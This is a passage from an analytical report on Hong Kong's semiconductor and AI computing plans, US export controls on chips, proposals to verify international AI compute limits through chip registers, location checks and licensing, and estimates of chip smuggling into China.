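MRDI will also run a national manufacturing innovation centre in the same building, the first outside the mainland. The Hong Kong government set aside HK$220 million for it in February 2026 and signed an agreement on it with China's industry ministry in July. After construction, the central government will assess the centre for one to three years before accrediting it. Sun said the centre would work on power chips for extreme environments and the processes and equipment to make them, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港北都一體化發展　微電子研發院中試線料年底運作* (2026). Such chips must withstand unusual heat, voltage or radiation, and they have civilian uses as well as obvious ones in aircraft, satellites and weapons.

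Oriental Materials, an affiliate of a company from Henan province, plans to make chipmaking equipment nearby. The Standard reports that its factory will cost more than HK$800 million, of which the government is paying about HK$200 million. The products will include furnaces, etching machines and machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers. The company planned to complete the building by the end of 2026 and start production around June 2027. It expects to hire more than 100 senior specialists in Hong Kong and sell to the mainland, Southeast Asia and Central Asia.

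The government hopes that larger factories will follow at San Tin Technopole, a planned technology district beside Shenzhen with space for prototypes, pilot production and mass production. The neighbouring Hetao park opened in December 2025 and concentrates on research. More than 100 companies and institutions have been moving in. San Tin is at a much earlier stage, and in November 2026 lawmakers were examining a request for another HK$27 billion for it.

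The government is also setting up a technology fund to bring in private investors. It will contribute up to HK$10 billion, about a fifth of it for semiconductors and smart devices, and fund managers must raise at least three times as much elsewhere. They must put at least a quarter of the money into manufacturing in Hong Kong.

| Project | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MRDI and its pilot lines | HK$2.84 billion, public | Installing equipment; due to start by the end of 2026 |
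| National manufacturing innovation centre | HK$220 million, public | Agreement signed in July; accreditation still to come |
| Oriental Materials factory | Over HK$800 million, about HK$200 million of it public | Production due around June 2027 |
| Technology fund | Up to HK$10 billion, public; at least HK$30 billion, private | Due to start in 2026; choosing managers in April |
| San Tin Technopole | HK$27 billion requested for the second round | Before lawmakers |
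| Sandy Ridge data centre | At least HK$23.8 billion | Under construction; full capacity planned for 2032 |

### Why the pilot lines will not make AI chips

MRDI's lines will make "third-generation semiconductors", a Chinese term in which the generation refers to the material rather than how advanced the chip is. Silicon belongs to the first generation, gallium arsenide to the second, and silicon carbide and gallium nitride to the third. The Nvidia H200 and Huawei Ascend are therefore first-generation semiconductors, because they are made of silicon.

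An AI processor does arithmetic with tens of billions of tiny transistors working together. A power chip may act as a single large switch, turning a strong current on and off many thousands of times a second so that the surrounding circuit can change the voltage. Makers of power chips do not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and success with power chips would bring Hong Kong no closer to making an AI processor.

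Silicon carbide and gallium nitride make good switches because they can withstand an electric field about ten times as strong as silicon can before breaking down. A device made of either can therefore be thinner for the same voltage. This lowers its resistance, so it wastes less electricity as heat. The device can also switch faster, which lets engineers use smaller coils and capacitors.

These chips matter to AI because data centres need many of them. Electricity reaches a large site at thousands of volts of alternating current, but an AI processor needs less than one volt of direct current. In a typical design, transformers reduce the supply to a few hundred volts, and a backup system converts it to direct current and back. Power units in each rack then convert it to direct current at about 54 volts, and converters on the circuit boards reduce the voltage further. Silicon carbide suits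 the high-voltage stages and gallium nitride the later ones, although ordinary silicon usually handles the last step beside the processor.

Small improvements at each stage add up. Suppose there are four stages and each is 97 per cent efficient. The chips then receive

0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5 per cent

of the electricity. If better switches raise each stage to 98.5 per cent, the chips receive about 94 per cent. A data centre whose chips use 100 megawatts would need about 106 megawatts from the grid instead of 113, before cooling.

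Higher voltages inside the building save more energy. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips that draws 135 kilowatts needs a current of 2,500 amperes at 54 volts but about 170 amperes at 800 volts. The heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose about 220 times less at the higher voltage. Nvidia is moving to 800-volt racks for this reason, and the switch will increase demand for both materials.

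Hong Kong will have strong competition for this business. Nvidia's partners on the 800-volt design already include Innoscience, a gallium nitride specialist from Suzhou. Mainland silicon carbide companies have expanded so fast that prices have collapsed. The American pioneer Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in June 2025. A research line does not have to be profitable, but any factory that grew out of it would have to make money at these low prices.

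### Computing capacity

The government reports that Hong Kong has 5,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A supercomputing centre at Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, supplies 60 per cent of it, according to Zhitong Finance's *Hong Kong's AI infrastructure has reached 5,000 PFLOPS*. The centre opened in late 2024.

A HK$3 billion AI subsidy scheme helps universities, start-ups and others pay to use the centre. By June 2026 it had approved more than 30 projects, including language models and medical AI. Cyberport said in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of the capacity was in use. That is encouraging, but the subsidy can cover most of the price, so the figure is weak evidence of how much computing power users would buy without it.

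The planned data centre at Sandy Ridge, near the border, is far larger. The government granted 11 hectares there to a computing company from Hebei province in March 2026, and construction has begun. Xinhua's *Hong Kong pushes ahead with AI development* (2026) reports that the centre should provide 180,000 petaflops by 2032, 36 times the city's present capacity.

To compare that figure with other countries' chips, one has to know which numerical precision it refers to, and the government's announcements do not specify it. If it refers to 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do 0.989 petaflops, the site would have

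180,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 182,000 H100-equivalents.

At other precisions the same figure means something very different.

| Precision behind the 180,000 petaflops | Speed of one H100 (petaflops) | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 91,000 | 0.5% |
| 16-bit | 0.989 | 182,000 | 0.9% |
| 32-bit, standard arithmetic | 0.067 | 2.7 million | 13% |

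The 16-bit reading is the most likely, because Chinese figures for AI computing usually use 16-bit speeds. The 32-bit reading looks impossible because, if the investment of about US$3 billion includes the chips, each H100-equivalent would have cost US$1,100. If the planners used the "sparse" speeds that chipmakers often advertise, every number in the table should be halved.

Global AI compute will also be much larger by the time Sandy Ridge opens. At the recent growth rate, it increases tenfold in about two and a half years. Even if a tenfold increase took until 2032, the site's share would then be about 0.1 per cent on the 16-bit reading. The site would have nearly five times as many chips as India's public scheme now has, which is plenty for a city of 7.5 million people but would not make Hong Kong a major AI power.

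John Lee, the city's chief executive, has presented the expansion as a way to get ahead of London and New York, but it is less clear who will use it. A government-commissioned study in 2024 estimated that the city would need 15,000 petaflops by 2030, according to the South China Morning Post. Sandy Ridge would supply twelve times as much two years later. The estimate may well have been too low, since it came before most of the recent growth in AI use, but a site this large probably needs customers from the mainland.

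### Part of China under American export law

For decades the United States treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China, a policy that Congress wrote into law in 1992. Some goods that needed a licence for Shanghai could go to Hong Kong without one. That ended in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The American government first suspended Hong Kong's special licence exceptions, then in December stopped listing the city as a separate destination in its export rules.

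A university in Hong Kong that wants Nvidia's H200 therefore faces the same licensing process as one in Shanghai, and applications for Nvidia's newer chips face a presumption of denial. Because the company behind Sandy Ridge is based in Hebei, the controls would apply to it even outside China. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres counts Hong Kong companies as Chinese customers, so they cannot freely rent the chips abroad either.

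Sandy Ridge could use Chinese chips instead. If its capacity figure refers to 16-bit operations, it would need about 180,000 of Huawei's Ascend 960s, which are due in 2027. But Huawei already cannot meet demand on the mainland, where electricity is cheaper.

Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips do not apply inside Hong Kong's customs border. The roughly 600,000 H200s held up at that border have about 120 times the computing power in service in the city, and more than three times what Sandy Ridge is supposed to provide in 2032.

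The American rules also affect chipmaking tools. In 2023 Christopher Chao of Hong Kong Polytechnic University questioned in the South China Morning Post's *Experts lay out steps Hong Kong can take to leap ahead* whether the city could get the equipment it needed, though he thought it had better access to Western technology than the mainland did. MRDI's choice of power chips helps, because the strictest controls are on tools for advanced processors. But the reactors used to grow gallium nitride are on the American control list, and a partnership with a Chinese ministry on chips for extreme environments is unlikely to reassure American officials.

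Oriental Materials' chairman says the company chose Hong Kong for the city's research, finance and international connections. Its factory may still have to do without many American components, because American rules require a licence for parts that will go into chipmaking equipment built in China.

Some local companies benefit from the restrictions. TVB News reports that the "Lion Rock Chip", which helps manage data centres, gets most of its orders from the mainland. One of its backers, Alan Chan of Full Vision Capital, said the aim was to use only their own technology so that no foreign government could suddenly cut off supply.

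### The trading port

Hong Kong makes almost no chips but is one of the world's largest traders of them. Electronics companies ship components through the city to mainland factories and send finished goods back the same way. The city has few tariffs, and distributors can find a buyer, a bank and a flight to almost anywhere within a day. Exports have recently grown at double-digit rates for several quarters, partly because of demand for AI-related products, according to Xinhua's *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100 bln HKD in Hong Kong* (2026).

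The same advantages help people who want to evade controls. Setting up a company in Hong Kong is cheap, and a trader can buy chips through one company, sell them through another and close both before an investigator arrives. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States blacklisted many Hong Kong traders for supplying Russia with electronics. In June 2024 it also blacklisted eight addresses in the city, because new shell companies kept appearing at them.

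Hong Kong has its own export controls, which require licences for sensitive goods on international lists. It enforces United Nations sanctions but says it has no duty to enforce those that one country imposes alone. A shipment that breaks American law can therefore be legal in Hong Kong. The government sees this as a matter of principle, but it makes business harder for legitimate traders, since foreign suppliers and banks have to examine a Hong Kong buyer more closely than one in Tokyo.

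### Mainland companies on the Hong Kong stock exchange

Hong Kong's biggest contribution to Chinese chipmaking is probably money. Xinhua reports that AI-related companies raised nearly HK$100 billion by listing in the city between December 2025 and May 2026, about 55 per cent of the total from new listings. That is about 35 times MRDI's entire budget. The AI chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX both listed in January.

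Biren has been on the US Entity List since October 2023, which restricts the goods and technology it can buy but does not stop it from selling shares. Paul Chan, quoted in *HK plays key role in mainland tech firms' global expansion* (Zhang, 2026), argues that listing in Hong Kong lets international investors share in the growth of mainland companies and exposes those companies to the city's market discipline.

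The government wants some of these companies to set up operations in Hong Kong as well as list their shares there. A listing alone creates work for bankers and lawyers rather than for the people the semiconductor programme is meant to employ. In March 2026 Lillian Cheong, a deputy to Sun, visited GigaDevice, a Beijing chip designer listed in both Hong Kong and the mainland. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *USITI attends ZGC Forum Annual Conference activities in Beijing* (2026) describes efforts to persuade such companies to set up research, pilot production and headquarters in the city.

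### Doubts and replies

In *Hong Kong's AI push needs a broader vision and more realistic goals* (Ip, 2026), published in June, Regina Ip called the city's spending "a pittance" beside American investment. She is the convenor of the Executive Council, which advises the chief executive. The sums she listed for MRDI, the AI subsidies and a new AI research institute total HK$6.84 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the US$800 billion that Goldman Sachs expected to flow into AI in the United States in 2026.

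She also reported doubts about whether Sandy Ridge can make money, because electricity costs more in Hong Kong than on the mainland. A site with 182,000 H100s would draw about 230 megawatts before cooling, or 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra 10 Hong Kong cents per kilowatt-hour would add HK$200 million to the annual bill. Newer chips will need less power for the same work, but a competitor in Guangdong would save just as much power by using them.

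Lawmakers have focused on San Tin, questioning its timetable, its budget and the filling of fish ponds there, according to The Star's *Hong Kong lawmakers raise concerns about fresh HK$27 billion funding* (2026). The ponds are part of a wetland that migrating birds use, and the government plans to create a conservation park nearby to compensate. The government sees San Tin as the place where work from Hetao can move into mass production, for which Hong Kong otherwise has little land.

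Chiu asked how the government would make sure that its technology fund paid for production in Hong Kong. Sun replied that a binding agreement with each fund manager would include this requirement, and that the managers would report regularly to a steering committee. These measures can stop managers from ignoring the requirement, but they do not create good local factories to invest in.

A shortage of skilled people may limit the programme more than a shortage of money. The Standard points out that Shenzhen offers space and engineers at a fraction of the cost, that Hong Kong's talent pool is small and that many capable people have left in recent years. The government is responding by recruiting abroad, and Gao says specialists are now leaving the United States for Hong Kong. MRDI's target of about 200 staff seems achievable, but a manufacturing industry at San Tin would need many times that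 number.

Critics also say the government has no clear idea of what these projects are for. HKUST's *Hong Kong’s first five-year plan needs a governing proposition* says that much of the consultation paper for the five-year plan read like a collection of earlier policies. The final plan added indicators, but its semiconductor projects still serve several purposes. The pilot lines are for research on power chips, Sandy Ridge is a commercial data centre, and San Tin is as much a property development as an industrial one. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the plan aims to give investors stable guidance, not to impose mainland-style economic management. If so, much depends on whether private companies follow it, and the best early test will be how many of them pay to use MRDI's lines in 2027.

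## The case for using chips to enforce international limits on AI

Washington, Beijing and Hong Kong all treat computing power as a national asset. Some researchers want to use AI chips to check that nobody trains or runs AI systems that endanger everyone. Rival governments could share this goal, and the checks would cover their own companies too. The researchers worry about models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, or that people could no longer control.

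A government that feared such systems would still hesitate to stop its own companies if it couldn't tell whether its rivals had stopped theirs. Promises about algorithms are nearly impossible to check, but large training runs need a lot of hardware. Imagine a treaty under which nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without permission. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need

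10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. The treaty could also ignore almost all other electronics, since leading AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer limits on compute to tests of finished models, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for and because a limit applies before the model exists. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so the paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with fewer operations.

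### Two designs for an agreement

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the nuclear material that countries can export to states that do not comply with its safeguards. The proposed agency and agreement would do the same for AI.

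National regulators would come first. Developers would notify them before large training runs, and might later have to show that a run was acceptably safe. The international agency would set common standards, check that members met them and help members share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would start by comparing companies' published policies with what they did, then move on to remote monitoring and eventually inspect the largest data centres.

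Members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of leading chips to states that did not comply. They would begin by setting up a register of chips. As few as six companies would have to report to it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last registered holder would be responsible. Belfield argues that states would have a lasting reason to comply, because any stockpile of chips soon goes out of date.

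He expects all this to take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957 but didn't agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s. His paper, written in September 2024, also builds on the executive order that made American developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Al Ramiah and seven colleagues, including Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, propose a more drastic design. Their "Compute Pause Button" could stop all training above a limit. Governments would cap the number of AI chips that factories could make, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for controlled substances. Chips would stop working when they had used up an allowance, and cloud companies would have to verify who their large customers were.

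| Task | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chipmakers, sellers and large buyers report to a register | Chip factories report output and sales to an international register |
| Licensing | National regulators approve large training runs; members refuse chips to non-compliant states | A national regulator or treaty body gives each chip operator a compute allowance and renews it |
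| Inspecting | National auditors, then an international agency | Certified auditors, plus inspectors from an international body or national regulators |

### Registering chips and checking where they are

A register begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity. Every sale then adds an entry, until someone destroys the chip. Inspectors do not need to see every chip to catch a large diversion. If a data centre's owner has registered 30,000 chips and secretly sold 1,500 of them, each randomly chosen chip has a 5 per cent chance of being missing. The chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one missing chip is

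1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

Between visits, the chips could confirm their own location. A server in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means that

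distance ≤ 300 km × t ÷ 2 = 150 km × t.

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a chip that replies by cable can be at most roughly 100 kilometres away for each millisecond between query and reply. The true distance is usually much shorter because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

For example, a server in Singapore might check a data centre across the strait in Johor. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away, or 300 if the signal travelled through fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply that took 20 milliseconds would prove little, because Johor and southern China are both within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore. The method therefore needs servers close to the chips.

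Belfield says that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to respond, but this estimate is far too low. Beijing is about 7,800 kilometres from Frankfurt, so a signal from a server in Frankfurt would take at least 52 milliseconds to reach a chip in Beijing and return, which is easy to measure.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can never seem closer to the server than it is. To beat the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a computer near the server, so the check's security depends on how well the chip protects the key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

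### Checking and licensing what chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. Cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours, power use and network traffic, and software can often recognise AI training from these records. The software was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

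A trusted execution environment gives stronger evidence. It is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and it can sign a statement about which program ran there. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari notes that it did not yet work across many chips at once, which a large training run requires. Nvidia has since advertised the feature for whole racks of 72 Rubin chips, which is still a tiny fraction of the chips in such a run.

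Another method, proof of training, uses spot checks. While training a model, the developer saves copies of its weights at intervals and records the order of the training data. Software on the chips stores a short digital fingerprint of the weights they hold. An inspector later picks some chips and compares their fingerprints with the developer's records. The inspector can then load one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If it does not, the developer probably trained something else.

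With multi-party licensing, chips would enforce a limit themselves. Each chip would hold the public keys of several governments and count its own operations. Its operator might apply for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to run an H100 at full speed for a month. Each government that approved would sign the licence, and the chip would run only if it found enough valid signatures. Once the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until it received a new licence. The licence could be delivered on a memory stick, so the system would work even in a data centre with no internet connection.

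A developer might evade such allowances by splitting a large training run into many small ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chips attach a receipt to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. The next chip would add its own share, so the finished model's receipt would show the total.

The circuits need not take up much space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That comes to 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have room for protection against determined attackers.

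Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to compare serial numbers with the register, look for opened casings and check that nobody had rewired the network. Such visits are politically difficult. Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield would therefore have inspectors visit only the biggest data centres, and perhaps only check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

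### What is ready and what still needs research

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, adapting a scale that engineers use for new technologies.

| Rating | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or products exist | Inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
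| Requires research | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' signatures |

Ansari based the ratings on published research and, where sources disagreed, chose the more cautious one. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. On that schedule, a programme started now would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

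Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about licensing, which they think manufacturers could add to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. They concede that this version would be easy to tamper with. It might be good enough for a company that wants to obey the law, but not for a state that intends to cheat.

No design will stop a government with a specialised laboratory from altering a single chip. But altering thousands would be impractical, and Ansari argues that a treaty only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA works in much the same way.

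In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and ask whether their measures would keep working as the compute needed to break an agreement fell. They divide enforcement into controlling what known data centres do, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet it gets less attention than the other tasks. By their count, the pause design that Koopmanschap himself worked on includes no measures for it.

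They draw on Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI compute totals about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had looked only for large data centres, and those it located held just 15 per cent of the total. It had traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents to their owners and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Less than 1 per cent of these would be enough for the 10²⁶ training run.

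Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, so they should find one that draws 37 megawatts. But if better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit to 10²⁵ operations, a violator would need only 2,900 H100s, which would draw less than 4 megawatts, as many ordinary buildings do. If governments also tracked every new chip, no more chips could go missing, so they would at least have to search only once.

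### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

No government yet requires chips to report their location. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would come closest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, whose consent was the last needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The negotiated text, published on 8 December, includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

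The March version would not necessarily require location checks by signal delay. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports a pause treaty, notes that Commerce could choose periodic audits instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips abroad. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move the evidence before the auditors arrived.

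The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip was and who used it. Rehman wants to make this compulsory, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty.

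The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

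Nvidia had already built something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that used signal delays to estimate which country a chip was in, starting with its Blackwell chips. Installation was optional. The software may help an honest cloud company keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

### Back doors, privacy and chips outside the scheme

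When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, the company's security chief, David Reber, replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states could use them too. This is a serious objection to licences, since anyone who stole a signing key could shut down hospitals and banks as well as dangerous training runs. The objection is weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is, but a foreign buyer has to trust that the circuit does nothing else.

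Governments have reason to be suspicious of security hardware designed by a rival. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British government's research agency ARIA, mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries could design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. If that proved impossible, each chip could carry two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself whenever their outputs disagreed. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The second processor might raise the added cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

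Someone could also sabotage the processors during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

For 5,000 devices it would be over 99 per cent. The inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw when they saw it. A few compromised chips would probably escape the sample, and they might be enough to steal a powerful model.

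Monitoring also exposes what companies and researchers are doing with their computers, though some checks reveal very little. An auditor could send a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip and learn only whether it was busy, because a chip in a training run would answer late. Checking the content of a training run is more intrusive, and Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Governments could also use a register of chips to favour large companies or suppress research they disliked.

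Millions of existing AI chips lack these features. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would make up only about 2 per cent of it four years later. But those still working could do as much as before, and at the end of 2025 there were enough for almost 700 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten propose moving these chips into monitored buildings, where inspectors could measure their power use and network traffic from outside and cut off the electricity if necessary. They admit it is an open question whether such measurements would work in every case.

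Chips that China makes for itself are a bigger problem for any scheme that relies on withholding American ones. The 950PR chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026 alone have the combined rated speed of about 380,000 H100s. An agreement covering them would need China's consent and inspectors in its chip factories. Ansari warns that governments have limited time to build these mechanisms, because the mechanisms depend on a few companies in a few countries making nearly all advanced chips.

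### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Belfield sees American export controls as the first stage of an international agreement. To catch smugglers, the United States and its allies need a register, audits and perhaps location checks, which an international agency could later take over. The controls also give other governments a reason to join. China currently cannot buy the best chips whatever it does, but under the Secure Chips Agreement it could gain access by accepting verified limits.

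The opposing argument is that controls make China distrust the mechanisms that an agreement would need. China's suspicions about the H20 are good evidence for this, even if its regulator also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. Beijing then denounced the Chip Security Act and two other bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Controls also give China a reason to make more chips that no American register covers. Belfield himself thinks an agency without China is more likely, partly because of the controls. Such an agency could hold its own members to the limits, but they would have little reason to accept limits that China did not.

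Mistrust alone does not rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s while they were enemies, and each used its own satellites to check on the other. Under the Chip Security Act, Washington would learn where exported chips were, but Beijing would learn nothing about American data centres. A treaty might use the same hardware, but both sides would need to receive its signals and accept limits.

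Much therefore depends on whether the United States would ever trade its export controls for verified limits on AI. Many supporters of the controls want as large a lead as possible, so they would be willing to give up little in a trade. When the United States relaxed the rules for the H200 in January 2026, it imposed conditions on military use and on who could rent the chips, but none on the size or danger of the models buyers could train. Domestic politics would also make a trade harder. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi that September.

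In a small reciprocal trial, each country would let the other check the location of a few thousand chips. This would need no new hardware if the chips could already cryptographically sign a reply to a location check. The trial would show whether either government was willing to be inspected, which American controls alone cannot show.

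## Whether governments can keep track of chips

Until chips have built-in location verification, governments have to use customs records, company audits and criminal investigations to work out where they are. Researchers using this evidence have produced very different estimates of how many banned chips have reached China. There is no reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

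### Diversion, rental and foreign subsidiaries

Diversion, which most people call smuggling, occurs when a controlled chip goes to a buyer or country that may not legally receive it, usually through intermediaries who give a false destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling such chips inside China is not illegal. Journalists have therefore been able to find dozens of dealers there and ask about their business.

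A Chinese developer can also pay to use chips that stay abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that such rental was generally legal. The November 2026 rule then required licences for the larger arrangements. The developer does not even need a network connection. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not have revealed this.

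A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary outside China. The subsidiary needs a licence just as its parent does, but officials first have to find out who the parent is. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

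### Estimates from known cases

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gave an early estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024. It drew on reports by six news outlets and extrapolated from the known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. One starts outside China, with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted. These total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling has been detected, so each known chip represents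 four, whereas each would represent ten if only a tenth had been detected. This calculation gives a median of 530,000.

The other calculation starts with dealers inside China. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 were active in 2024 and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

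Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on it, and all three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, counted only chips named in documents. It found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These counts are harder to dispute than a model's estimates, but they are very small, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade.

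Rental is even harder to estimate. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently do not share it with the US government, if they track it at all. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 would imply that China was renting 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than it had smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must, if only to learn how Chinese developers get around the existing rules.

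### What trade statistics can show

Two countries' trade figures rarely match, even when nobody is smuggling. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells an ordinary server to a distributor in Malaysia, who legally resells it to a company in Shanghai. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it counts goods by where they are shipped. China records an import from Taiwan because it counts them by where they were made. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. This difference in counting could in principle explain the whole gap.

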